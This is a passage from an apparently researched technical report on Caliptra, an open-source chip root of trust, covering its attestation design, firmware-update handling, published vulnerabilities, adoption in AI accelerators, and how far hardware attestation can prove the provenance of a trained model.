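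A server is more likely to ask an accelerator for evidence through SPDM. The program on the accelerator that answers SPDM requests, called the responder, doesn't need to hold an attestation key itself. It can ask Caliptra to sign through an interface called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE):

1. The responder asks DPE for a certificate. DPE derives a new key pair from the runtime firmware's secret and the stored measurements. It issues a "leaf" certificate that lists those measurements, and the runtime key signs it.
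2. The responder sends the server the leaf certificate and the certificates above it.
3. The server sends a nonce, and the responder passes the data to be signed to DPE.
4. DPE derives the leaf key again from the measurements it now holds, signs the data, and erases the key.

If the chip updates some of its firmware between steps 1 and 4 and sends Caliptra the new measurement, DPE will derive a different key in step 4, and the signature won't match the old certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that the measurements in the certificate are still the ones Caliptra holds. An ordinary TPM quote also reports current register values, but here the signing key itself depends on the measurements.

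Like a TPM, Caliptra won't catch an intruder who gets in through a bug in running firmware, because nobody sends it a new measurement.

If Caliptra's firmware won't load, the operator may still need to start the chip to find the fault. The surrounding chip can then send Caliptra a command to disable attestation. Caliptra replaces its current secret with zeros and derives a new key from them. It can still produce signatures, but they don't chain to the vendor, so a verifier will reject them.

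### Updates without a restart

Data centre operators often want to patch firmware while a chip keeps working, which the specification calls a hitless update. This creates a problem for attestation, because the evidence might show only the latest version, when an attacker could have exploited a vulnerability in an earlier one.

Caliptra therefore keeps two registers for its runtime firmware. PCR2 covers the current version, and PCR3 accumulates every version since the last cold boot. Suppose versions A, B and C have measurements 12, 40 and 65, and version B has a serious hole. With the toy hash:

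| Updates since boot | PCR2 (current) | PCR3 (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 65 | 19 |
| A, then B, then C | 65 | 88 |

PCR2 is the same in both cases, but PCR3 shows whether B ever ran. The verifier first uses the runtime certificate to check that C is running now. If the verifier trusts C, it can rely on C's report of PCR3 and replay the log to find out which versions ran before C. While B was running, an attacker could have altered measurements that Caliptra kept in ordinary memory, but they couldn't have removed B from PCR3.

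The surrounding chip's firmware can have a similar history, but only if the chip sends Caliptra a new measurement after each update.

### Passive mode and subsystem mode

Caliptra can run in two modes, which differ in how much the verifier has to trust the surrounding chip.

In passive mode, the only mode in Caliptra 1.x, the surrounding chip controls its own boot. Its boot code fetches and checks each piece of firmware, sends Caliptra the measurement, and runs the firmware. Caliptra checks its own firmware, but it can't stop the surrounding chip from running firmware that doesn't match the measurement. Later versions of Caliptra 1.x firmware can check a measurement against a signed list of approved hashes and report whether it matches, but the surrounding chip can ignore the result.

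Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. Caliptra comes with a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the vendor's boot firmware:

1. A management controller on the server's board sends Caliptra its own firmware, which Caliptra checks and starts.
2. The controller sends a signed manifest with the approved hashes of the chip's other firmware.
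3. Caliptra copies the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU can't yet access. It hashes the firmware there, compares the hash with the manifest, and lets the MCU run it only if they match.
4. The MCU fetches the rest of the chip's firmware. It passes each piece to Caliptra for hashing and asks for approval, and Caliptra turns on a "go" signal if the hash is in the manifest.

Step 3 improves on passive mode because Caliptra hashes the MCU's firmware in the memory the MCU will run it from, so no other part of the chip has to report the hash correctly.

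Step 4 is less certain. The specification says the chip must not run or use firmware before Caliptra approves it. But the circuits that enforce this are outside the subsystem, where the chip's designer has to build them, and the specification only gives recommendations. The MCU also handles the firmware in transit, so malicious MCU firmware might send Caliptra an approved program to hash but load a different one, unless the chip's wiring prevents it.

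So a customer who knows that an accelerator contains Caliptra also needs to know which mode it uses and which parts of the chip the go signal controls.

### Firmware that Caliptra never measures

Suppose an accelerator runs twelve pieces of firmware, but its boot code sends Caliptra the hashes of only eleven. The twelfth controls the links to other accelerators. Caliptra can still produce a fresh quote with a valid signature, and all eleven measurements can match their reference values. A verifier who doesn't know to expect twelve measurements won't notice the omission.

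The boot code could also load altered firmware and send Caliptra the hash of the approved version. CHIPS Alliance lists this in the threat table of its main specification as "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra", where SoC (system on a chip) means the surrounding chip. The mitigation column is blank for this threat.

This is the main limit on Caliptra's evidence, and I don't think a better signature scheme would remove it. A block that covers a quarter of a square millimetre can't monitor everything that happens on a large accelerator, so someone has to connect it to the parts that matter.

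As with forged certificates, this matters most when one company both designs and operates the accelerator. A separate operator can't rewrite the code in the chip's ROM, so it would need the vendor's help or a bug to send false measurements.

Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are open source, but the firmware that moves data around an accelerator and schedules its calculations can remain the vendor's secret. Caliptra would report that firmware only as a hash, which can identify a release but not show what the code does.

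A customer also can't tell from the source code whether the finished chip matches it. The project's trademark rules require vendors to use the main blocks of the subsystem unchanged, but the specification doesn't cover how a factory turns the design into a chip.

A vendor that uses subsystem mode could reduce the problem by publishing only the MCU's ROM and firmware and a list of every processor on the accelerator that runs firmware. Outsiders could then check that the MCU sends each piece of firmware to Caliptra and loads the same piece that Caliptra hashed. They would still have to trust the vendor about the wiring, but there would be much less code they had to trust without inspecting it.

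### Post-quantum signatures and version 2.1

Most of today's attestation signatures use elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out a chip's private key from its public key and then forge the chip's signatures. This is a particular concern for an identity that lasts as long as the chip, and it also matters to anyone who keeps attestation evidence as a record. Someone who recovered a chip's key in 2040 could produce a false quote that appeared to come from 2026, unless the verifier had proof of when they received the original.

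Caliptra 2.0, whose specification dates from July 2025, makes two key pairs at each step from the IDevID to the FMC. One uses an elliptic curve, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The main drawback of ML-DSA-87 is its size, since each signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature.

The protection didn't cover every kind of evidence at first. In the 2.0.1 runtime specification, Caliptra can sign a PCR quote with either scheme, but DPE uses only elliptic curves. Later firmware seems to have added ML-DSA to DPE, since OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) mentions an ML-DSA version of the DPE command.

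Version 2.1 followed on 15 October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says it includes Adams Bridge 2.0, a new version of the circuitry for post-quantum cryptography. Adams Bridge 2.0 supports ML-DSA and also ML-KEM, both with defences against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a key from signs such as the chip's power use. Two parties can use ML-KEM to agree on an encryption key, which protects their traffic against someone who records it now and hopes to decrypt it with a future quantum computer.

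Most of the other additions have little to do with attestation. One, L.O.C.K., manages the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. Version 2.1 also lets vendors encrypt the MCU's firmware in subsystem mode. This protects their trade secrets, but outsiders who have only the encrypted copy can't read it. A vendor that wanted outside scrutiny would have to publish an unencrypted copy too.

Caliptra 2.2 lets chips receive their boot firmware over USB, according to CHIPS Alliance's programme for an October 2026 conference. Google, Microsoft and the engineering organisation lowRISC helped extend its hardware testing. A separate talk proposed a way for chips to generate new certificate chains from their internal secrets, so their identities wouldn't have to stay fixed for life.

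### Reviews and security flaws

NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra before its first full release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the assessment, which covered the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. They retested the fixes in the week of 9 October 2023 and found one new problem. By 13 October, the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every problem in the report.

This was a useful check on the early design, but it provides little evidence about a chip with version 2.1. The 1.0 specification came out five months after the retest, and subsystem mode didn't arrive until 2025.

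The Open Compute Project also runs S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme for more regular reviews. An approved firm reviews a vendor's firmware and produces a short report that identifies the exact version by its hash. If that hash matches the one in a chip's certificate, the verifier knows that an outside firm has reviewed the firmware recorded in the certificate. A review of Caliptra's firmware wouldn't cover the accelerator's other firmware, so a customer should look for reports on both.

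OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists several Caliptra flaws that came to light in 2026. The most serious by published score is OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), from June. Caliptra's runtime firmware mishandled the result of one of its own functions, so an attacker with high privileges could bypass Caliptra's check of the MCU's firmware during a hitless update. The flaw affected versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0.

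The flaw that matters most for attestation has only a medium severity score. OSV's August entry, *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), describes a flaw in hitless updates of Caliptra's firmware in subsystem mode. The ROM verified the new firmware in one place, then loaded it from memory that an attacker might be able to change between the two steps. Caliptra would then run the altered firmware but still report the hash of the version it had verified.

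In the example with versions A, B and C, the verifier trusts C's report because the runtime certificate contains C's hash. With this flaw, the certificate could contain C's hash while the chip ran something else. Every signature would be valid, and the verifier would have no obvious way to notice.

An attacker first needs control of the MCU's firmware and access to suitable memory, which is probably why the score isn't higher. But the June flaw might have given an attacker that control on a chip that ran version 2.1.0 of both the ROM and the runtime firmware.

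Vendors can fix the June flaw with a firmware update. The August flaw is in the ROM, which nobody can rewrite once the chip is made. Vendors can correct the ROM in new chips, but for existing ones they'd have to block the attack another way, such as by restricting what the MCU can access.

The other flaws are less important here. In July, OSV listed one that let a privileged local attacker stop Caliptra from working. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) says that a token for unlocking debugging on one chip could work on others that shared the same unlocking authority, though an attacker still couldn't reuse an old token.

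A closed design could contain similar flaws that outsiders never hear about, so these flaws are not a reason to prefer one. But verifiers do have to keep up with them, which is difficult because the records are sometimes contradictory. For the August flaw, OSV lists ROM version 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one.

The certificate contains the runtime firmware's hash and security version number, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. The ROM is harder to check because the certificate fields in the specification don't include its hash. Caliptra has a command that returns the ROM's revision, but the reply isn't signed, so a customer would have to ask the vendor which ROM is in the chip.

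## Which AI accelerators contain Caliptra, and who can read its evidence?

No major AI chipmaker appears to have said publicly that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra. Google comes closest, but it refers to TPUs in general, not to a specific generation. Some accelerators may well contain Caliptra, since product announcements often leave out security details.

A company can join the Caliptra project without building the Caliptra block into any accelerator. Even if its chip contains the block, the company might not collect the evidence, or might collect it in its own data centres without showing it to customers. Announcements often don't make clear which of these things a company has done, and outsiders have nothing to check until the company offers customers an interface for reading the evidence.

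### What the founders have promised

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in October 2022. At the time, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and his colleague Bryan Kelly described it as a reusable block for chips such as "CPUs, GPUs, and accelerators", but this didn't commit any company to using it. CHIPS Alliance lets anyone integrate the design, including companies that aren't members.

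Later statements about integration were just as general. At Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference, the project reported "multiple partners planning products". In April 2024, *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported that companies were integrating Caliptra into their chips. In October 2025, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, cited "broad adoption", again without naming a chip. After the 2.1 release, the analyst firm ABI Research wrote that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line and that it expected progress to speed up in 2026.

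The founders intended customers to see the evidence. One of the 2023 slides lists "tenant visible" device measurements as a reason for putting the same root of trust in every chip. It shows an accelerator, a CPU, a network card and a server's management controller alongside Azure Attestation, the Microsoft service that checks evidence. If Microsoft built this and passed on only the service's result, customers would get only Microsoft's own assessment of its machines.

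### Google's TPUs

In its September 2024 account of Titanium, Google says Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". A table in the same document lists Caliptra as protecting "CPUs or GPUs" and omits TPUs. Neither list looks exhaustive, so I wouldn't conclude much from the difference.

The date matters more, because the project finished version 1.0 of Caliptra in early 2024 and a large chip usually takes a year or more to go from finished design to data centre. A TPU already in use that September could have contained Caliptra only if Google had built in a pre-release version. That's possible, since Google helped write the design, but Google may instead have been describing its plans for the architecture. It had much more time to include Caliptra in TPU 8t, which it introduced in April 2026.

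Google has also said that it extended Titanium to TPU hardware for Private AI Compute, starting with Trillium. Caliptra is part of Titanium, which makes it more likely that recent TPUs contain Caliptra. But Titan is also part of Titanium and can check an accelerator's boot firmware from outside the chip, so Google could have extended Titanium to TPUs without putting Caliptra in them.

Google describes Caliptra as letting "the system" verify firmware. That system is Google's own, so the evidence would stay within Google's fleet, whichever chips contain Caliptra.

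### Microsoft's Maia

Maia is Microsoft's family of AI accelerators. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), published in January 2026, describes Maia 200's memory, arithmetic, network and software at length but doesn't mention Caliptra, attestation or a root of trust. It says that Azure's control plane, the software that manages Azure's servers, handles firmware rollouts and health monitoring for the whole fleet. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*, also says the control plane provides security "at both the chip and rack levels". Microsoft probably knows which firmware each Maia chip runs, but neither account describes a way for anyone else to find out.

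Maia is mainly an inference chip, but Microsoft's Superintelligence team also plans to use Maia 200 to generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning for in-house models. A full account of how Microsoft trained those models would have to include this work, just as an account of Anthropic's training would have to include the rollouts it runs on Trainium.

Maia 300 will matter more because of its scale. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that from 2027 Microsoft will deploy the Maia family at multi-gigawatt scale as the primary inference system for its own products. InfoQ's summary of Maia 300 covers its network and efficiency, but not whether it contains Caliptra.

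### AMD and NVIDIA

AMD (2026) launched its Instinct MI400 GPUs in July 2026. One of them, the MI455X, is for training frontier models as well as inference. AMD lists secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections", but doesn't name Caliptra.

None of these features implies that Caliptra is present. Secure boot doesn't by itself produce a report that an outsider can check. The encrypted links do require each GPU to have a way to tell that the device at the other end is genuine, but AMD could use either a Caliptra identity for this or one from its own security hardware, which has handled secure boot in its processors for years.

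The earlier MI350 series went on sale in 2025, so its designers had about a year longer to include Caliptra than those of the 2024 TPUs, though the schedule was still tight. AMD's role as a founder of Caliptra doesn't establish whether the series contains it.

NVIDIA also helped to found Caliptra. According to ABI Research, though, it uses a proprietary root of trust for each family of chips that goes into its GPUs and network processors, and wants to keep both that and Caliptra as options. The Rubin generation presumably also uses a proprietary root of trust, though NVIDIA could include Caliptra as well.

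Whether Rubin contains Caliptra may not matter much to its customers. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection among them and extends confidential computing to the whole rack. NVIDIA has given customers signed GPU reports and published reference measurements without relying on Caliptra. Caliptra is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accelerator to offer customers evidence.

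### Meta and the remaining makers

It's unclear whether Meta's accelerator, MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), contains Caliptra. Meta isn't one of Caliptra's four founders, and ABI Research doesn't name it among the core members, but that list is incomplete and non-members can use the design too.

Axiado, a smaller company, does name a chip, the Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU), which it offers with Caliptra 1.0 as an option. Caliptra measures the firmware of another security block in the TCU before that block runs it. But the TCU is for controlling and securing servers. Even if the TCU sat in the same server as an AI accelerator, its Caliptra wouldn't give the accelerator a signing key.

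In the table, "confirmed" means that the maker names Caliptra in that product, and "not stated" means that the maker has described the product without mentioning Caliptra. "Open" means that there isn't enough evidence for either label. None of these chips is "planned", which would mean that the maker has promised to put Caliptra in a named future accelerator.

| Chip | Strongest public statement | Caliptra? |
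|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Google names TPUs among the kinds of chip Caliptra helps to secure | Not stated for any generation |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Azure's control plane provides security and manages firmware | Not stated |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | Microsoft plans multi-gigawatt deployment from 2027 | Open |
| AMD Instinct MI350 | AMD helped to found the project | Open |
| AMD Instinct MI400 | Secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs | Not stated |
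| NVIDIA Rubin | Confidential computing across a rack | Open, probably NVIDIA's own root of trust |
| Meta MTIA | None | Open |
| Axiado TCU (not an accelerator) | Caliptra 1.0 is an option | Confirmed |

Even if one of the accelerators were confirmed to contain Caliptra, a verifier would still need to know the version, because a chip with Caliptra 1.x can only use the weaker passive mode.

### Is Caliptra in every new Azure server?

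In Microsoft's Hot Chips 2025 talk, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Kelly (2025) presented Caliptra as one of five building blocks of Azure's security. One slide includes the phrase "Deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025", but this may not settle which of Azure's AI accelerators contain Caliptra.

That slide is about a different building block, the Azure Integrated HSM. An HSM, or hardware security module, keeps cryptographic keys in a protected chip and uses them for programs, which never hold the keys themselves. Microsoft used to keep its HSMs in central clusters that servers contacted over the network, but it now puts a small one in each new server.

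The slides on Caliptra describe its design, including the number of logic gates in each part (1,640,145 in total), and list the tests each release must pass. They don't give a number of servers or name an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Hardware Security to Help Thwart the World’s 3rd Largest GDP* (2025), a live report of the talk, doesn't mention one either. But Kelly spoke five months before Microsoft announced Maia 200, so the omission is weak evidence about whether that chip contains Caliptra.

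Kelly also listed Azure's confidential computing products. They included virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which were already generally available, but nothing with Maia.

In April 2026, Microsoft went further with the HSM by publishing its firmware and an outside audit report. Microsoft said that customers and regulators could "cryptographically validate" the HSM's hardware, firmware and configuration. An outsider would want something close to this for Maia, but the HSM's validation doesn't extend to Maia, because an HSM can protect a key that a Maia server uses without measuring the accelerator's firmware.

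### From a chip with Caliptra to evidence a customer can use

Even if Microsoft announced that every Maia 200 contains Caliptra, a company that uses a model on Azure would still need three things to check the chip's report: the root certificate for Maia's keys, the reference measurements for Maia's firmware, and an interface that gives the company that report.

The certificate is especially important because Caliptra is open source, and the project provides emulators so that chip designers can test their software before they have a chip. An engineer could run the published firmware in an emulator on a laptop, with a made-up secret in place of the fuses, and produce certificates and signed quotes in the correct format, perhaps even with the correct hashes for Caliptra's firmware. The engineer couldn't produce the chipmaker's signature on the first certificate, so a customer needs a trustworthy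 copy of the maker's root certificate to tell the laptop from a Maia 200.

NVIDIA runs a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, that provides the certificates for checking its devices. Microsoft could do the same for Maia, but it would then be both endorser and operator, as Google is for TPUs in its own cloud.

The customer could work out reference measurements for the standard Caliptra firmware from its public source code. Only Microsoft can supply them for the rest of Maia's firmware, unless it publishes that code as well. The IETF's format for reference measurements is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which NVIDIA uses for its network devices. No maker has named a Caliptra-based accelerator, and none appears to have published a CoRIM for one.

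Microsoft could publish Maia's measurements in its existing firmware ledger, Code Transparency Services. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes the ledger as unalterable and covering firmware from Microsoft and its suppliers. As with Google's ledger, the customer would still need the chip's report to know whether a particular Maia was running a listed version.

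### Checking part of a firmware image

Makers may be reluctant to publish firmware that contains trade secrets. A proposal at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit might let them publish only part of it. A firmware image often contains many separate packages, but its measurement is usually one hash of the whole image. According to CHIPS Alliance, Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa proposed measuring each package separately, listing the packages in a public log, and combining the measurements into a Merkle root, a single hash at the top of a tree of hashes.

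The toy hash from earlier, the remainder after dividing by 89, shows how the tree works. Suppose an image has four packages, with measurements 12, 40, 65 and 31.

- The first pair gives H(12 || 40) = 1240 mod 89 = 83.
- The second pair gives H(65 || 31) = 6531 mod 89 = 34.
- The root is H(83 || 34) = 8334 mod 89 = 57.

The machine's attested record contains 57. If the customer has the code for the third package, they can compute its measurement, 65. The maker then needs to supply only two more numbers, 31 and 83. The customer uses these to compute 34 and then 57, which shows that the package is in the image without revealing what the other three contain. For an image with 1,000 packages, the maker would need to supply about ten hashes.

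Phadke and Zimmerle's proposal is for the management controllers on server boards, but the same arithmetic would work for an accelerator. A maker could publish the package that controls the links between chips and keep secret the one that schedules calculations. The customer would still know nothing about the secret packages, and a secret package might be able to interfere with the public one while the chip runs.

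### The interface

The remaining obstacle is getting the report to the cloud customer. Software in a rented virtual machine with a GPU attached can request the GPU's report. But customers who use a model through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for AI models, only send prompts and receive answers. Microsoft's software runs the chip, so these customers have no machine of their own from which to request a report.

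The customer may not know which kind of chip to ask about. Microsoft said Maia 200 would serve several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a fleet that also contains GPUs. According to Dighe and Levin, a service's operators can choose between types of hardware to suit cost, speed or capacity. Two identical prompts to the same model might therefore run on different chips, one on a Maia and the other on an NVIDIA GPU.

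Microsoft could attach evidence to the service's encrypted connection, so that the customer's software checks the chip before it sends a prompt. Google has promised something similar for the server software in Private AI Compute. Microsoft doesn't describe any such mechanism in its accounts of Maia 200.

### Letting operators and tenants issue certificates

Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD were scheduled to present a specification at the same summit on 15 October. According to CHIPS Alliance, it would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates in hardware, alongside the maker's. Until now, SPDM has lacked standard messages for this, so each vendor has needed its own integration.

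The specification, OCP Device Identity Provisioning, has to solve a problem with ordinary certificate requests. When a program asks a certificate authority to certify a key, it normally proves only that it holds the private half. An operator could generate a key in software, claim that it belonged to an accelerator, and get the tenant to certify it. An attested certificate request ties the new key to the device's existing identity and its measured state. In outline, enrolment could go like this:

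1. The tenant's certificate authority gets a list of the identity keys that the accelerator exposes.
2. It asks the accelerator for a certificate request for a newly generated key.
3. The accelerator returns the request with evidence that covers the new public key, its existing identity and its measurements.
4. The authority checks the evidence against the maker's certificate and the reference measurements. If everything is acceptable, it signs a certificate for the new key.
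5. The accelerator stores the new certificate and can present it in later checks.

An AI lab that rents 1,000 accelerators could enrol each one at the start of the contract and configure its software to send model weights only to devices with the lab's certificate. If the cloud operator later replaced an accelerator, even with a genuine chip of the same model, the lab would notice because the replacement would lack the certificate. The lab could also show an auditor a list of the enrolled keys, much as Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware it uses.

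I think this is the most useful of the new proposals for a tenant, but it only moves the difficult check to enrolment, when the lab still has to rely on the maker's certificate. If Google forged the identity of a TPU in its own cloud, the lab would certify the forgery and make the key look more trustworthy than it was. The lab's certificate also records a check at one moment, so the lab would still want fresh measurements later.

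For now, the specification uses messages that SPDM reserves for individual vendors. The Open Compute Project hopes that SPDM 1.5 will include standard ones. CHIPS Alliance expects open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra to adopt the specification. However, a tenant could use it only if the cloud operator passed the messages through to the device.

### Would the Caliptra name guarantee access?

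CHIPS Alliance publishes the Caliptra design under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and a committee of the four founding companies decides who may use the trademark. The main condition is that integrators leave the core blocks unchanged. This helps a verifier who already has a report, but it doesn't entitle customers to receive one.

CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides on compliance list the trademark, S.A.F.E. reviews and FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but not customer access to evidence. Two of the four companies on the committee that decides the terms, Google and Microsoft, run large clouds and design chips for their own use, so a rule requiring access would apply to both.

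S.A.F.E. reviews don't seem to guarantee access either. Microsoft, which set up the programme with Google and the Open Compute Project in 2023, describes them as evaluations of a manufacturer's security and doesn't mention any requirement for cloud operators to give customers the device's report. An accelerator could therefore contain unmodified Caliptra and pass every review even if its evidence went only to the company that runs it.

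## What would this evidence prove about a model trained on these chips?

A training run ends with a checkpoint, the set of files that holds the model's weights. A developer who says that a checkpoint came from a particular run is making six separate claims:

1. The run used a certain type and number of chips.
2. Those chips ran certain firmware.
3. The host servers booted a certain software image.
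4. The run used certain training code and settings.
5. The run used certain data.
6. The run produced this checkpoint, identified by its hash.

A provenance record is a signed statement that ties a checkpoint to the machines, code and data that produced it. Few outsiders need every part of it. A hospital worried about stolen patient records mostly wants to know about the data, while a regulator enforcing a limit on computing power wants to know about the chips. But the record's claims depend on each other. A hash of the data is weak evidence if the program that computed it ran on a server whose software nobody measured.

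### What each platform records

In the table, "checkable" means that an outsider can get signed evidence and check it, if they trust the company that signed it. "Operator's word" means that the cloud company probably knows the answer but gives outsiders nothing to check. "Unrecorded" means that the platform keeps no record unless the developer's own software makes one.

The last column describes an accelerator whose maker publishes the root certificate and reference values, and whose operator lets customers request the evidence. No announced accelerator with Caliptra meets that description yet.

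| Claim | Cloud TPU | TPU 8tx (not yet available) | Trainium2 | Caliptra-based chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Operator's word | Operator's word | Operator's word | Checkable |
| Accelerator firmware | Operator's word | Operator's word | Operator's word | Checkable, if the chip measures it |
| Host software image | Checkable | Operator's word | Checkable | Unrecorded |
| Training code and settings | Checkable, if the developer has them measured | Unrecorded | Checkable, if they are in the image | Unrecorded |
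| Data | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded |
| Checkpoint as the run's output | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Unrecorded |

The evidence from Google Cloud and AWS covers the host, and Caliptra's covers the chip, so a server with both would support the first three claims and probably the fourth. The entries in the 8tx column could improve a lot at launch if Google lets customers see the host's check of each accelerator. That still might not help much with large training runs, because Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents 8tx as a system for "secure and confidential inference".

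No platform automatically records the data or the checkpoint, but a developer can have a measured program hash both and put the hashes in a signed document.

### A run on 64 Trainium2 instances

An AI lab rents 64 Trn2 instances with 16 chips each (1,024 chips in total) and trains a model for 100 days. The lab's Attestable AMI contains its training program and settings, but no way to log in. An auditor has read the image's recipe, built the same image, and expects PCR4 to hold 42, as in the earlier toy example.

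1. Before training, the auditor sends each instance a different nonce and gets back 64 attestation documents. Each contains the instance's register values, its nonce, and the public half of a key pair that the training program has just made.
2. The auditor checks the documents and sends the instances a signed list of the 64 public keys. The program accepts connections only from machines that hold a key on the list, so no other machine can join the run over the network.
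3. During training, the program adds each record it reads to a running hash of the data.
4. At the end, each instance saves its share of the weights and hashes it. The program combines the 64 hashes into a single root hash.
5. The auditor sends 64 new nonces. Each instance requests another document and puts the hashes in its user data, a field that AWS provides for any extra data the customer wants signed.

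The auditor now holds 128 documents. A real run would probably produce more, because some machines would fail during the 100 days and each replacement would need its own documents.

The root hash in step 4 is necessary because the user data field holds at most 1,024 bytes. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes, so all 64 hashes would need 3,072 bytes. The instance can instead include four hashes, totaling 192 bytes: one each for the starting weights, the data and its own share of the final weights, plus the root hash.

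Suppose there are only two instances, and their shares of the weights are 5170 and 2846. The toy hashes of these shares are 08 and 87, which join to make 0887, so the root is 887 mod 89 = 86. If the lab later presents a checkpoint whose second share is 2847, that share's hash is 88 and the root becomes 87. Anyone with the checkpoint and the documents can see that it isn't the one the instances signed for.

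The lab will often change a model before releasing it, for example by quantizing it (storing the weights with fewer bits), so the released files have a different hash from the original. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) suggests splitting the process into parts. An outsider can repeat a deterministic step such as quantization and compare hashes, so only the training needs attestation.

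### A false claim that the documents expose

Suppose the lab tells the auditor that it kept a public benchmark's questions out of the training data. The approved training program includes a filter that removes them. To score higher on the benchmark, the lab boots three of the 64 instances from an image without the filter.

Those three instances have a different value in PCR4, so the auditor rejects them. The lab can't edit the value, because AWS's hypervisor signs it. The lab could pass the three nonces to instances that run the approved image, which would return valid documents containing their own public keys. But the three altered instances don't have the matching private keys, so they still couldn't join the run.

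The lab also couldn't boot the approved image and then remove the filter, unless it found a bug in the image's software. The documents are therefore strong evidence about the training code, as long as the auditor trusts AWS.

### A false claim that they miss

This time, the lab claims it trained the model from scratch in those 100 days. In fact, it had already trained the model on other chips, with data it doesn't want to disclose, and copied the finished weights onto the 64 instances.

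If the approved program hashes whatever file it finds in an output folder, all 128 documents pass. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a similar limit for the actions of AI agents. In its experiment, a TPM quote covered the hash of an agent's outcome, and a forged outcome failed the check. The quote tied the outcome to a particular machine state, but it didn't prove that the model would produce that outcome from the recorded input. The experiment used a TPM simulated in software, so it tested the protocol, not the hardware.

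A stricter training program would prevent the copying. It could generate the starting weights itself from a published random seed and resume only from a checkpoint whose hash appears in an earlier document. The auditor would read the code and confirm that only the training loop can write the final weights.

The lab might then have the hidden model write billions of words, list them as synthetic text, and train the new model on them. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Every hash would be accurate, but the auditor would still be wrong about where the new model's abilities came from. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists distillation among the techniques developers could use to get around limits on training compute. To catch the distillation, the auditor would have to look at the data and ask who or what wrote it.

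### Why 64 host documents aren't 1,024 chip identities

None of the 128 documents carries a signature from a Trainium chip. The approved program can report a count of 1,024, but the count doesn't identify any chip. If the lab reports two runs in different months, the auditor can't tell whether the same 1,024 chips were used for both. If AWS loaded different firmware onto 100 of the chips, the documents would look the same.

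Sixty-four valid documents wouldn't even prove that there were 64 instances, because one instance could produce them all by answering 64 nonces. Since May 2024, AWS has let customers look up the endorsement key of an instance's NitroTPM, which is unique to that instance (AWS, 2024). The approved program could put this key in the user data, and the auditor could compare it with the key AWS reports if the lab granted access to its account. This would establish that there were 64 instances. But the keys belong to virtual machines, so the auditor couldn't use them to track a chip from one customer to the next.

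The signed list of public keys has a similar gap. It controls the connections that the host software makes, but if the instances are part of UltraServers, chips in different instances also exchange data directly over NeuronLink, and the list doesn't control that traffic.

On servers with eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, a run with 1,024 accelerators would need 128 hosts. The auditor could get a quote from each host and evidence from its GPUs. Asad and Grunseid write that the links between GPUs in a server are encrypted in this mode, and that a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation passes.

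The number of chips matters because regulators use it to estimate how much computation went into a model. Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 100 days, 1,024 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model should carry extra safety obligations. If another 2,048 chips had worked on the model for 100 days, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold.

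The documents can't rule out those other chips, because attestation only provides evidence about machines that respond to it. To show that a developer did not use more computing power, someone has to know where the other chips are and what they were running. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly argues that if an international agreement sets a compute threshold, inspectors have to verify all the compute above it, and the agreement has to specify which types of chip to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

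*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how they produced the weights in a snapshot. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile untracked chips. The plan depends on the accelerator's firmware, which is the part that outsiders can't check on a TPU or a Trainium chip.

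### How close the prototypes come

PAL\*M is the closest prototype to a full provenance record. Its training proof covers the data, the final weights, the host, the GPU, the model's architecture, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model). It provides evidence for all six claims, but only for one chip.

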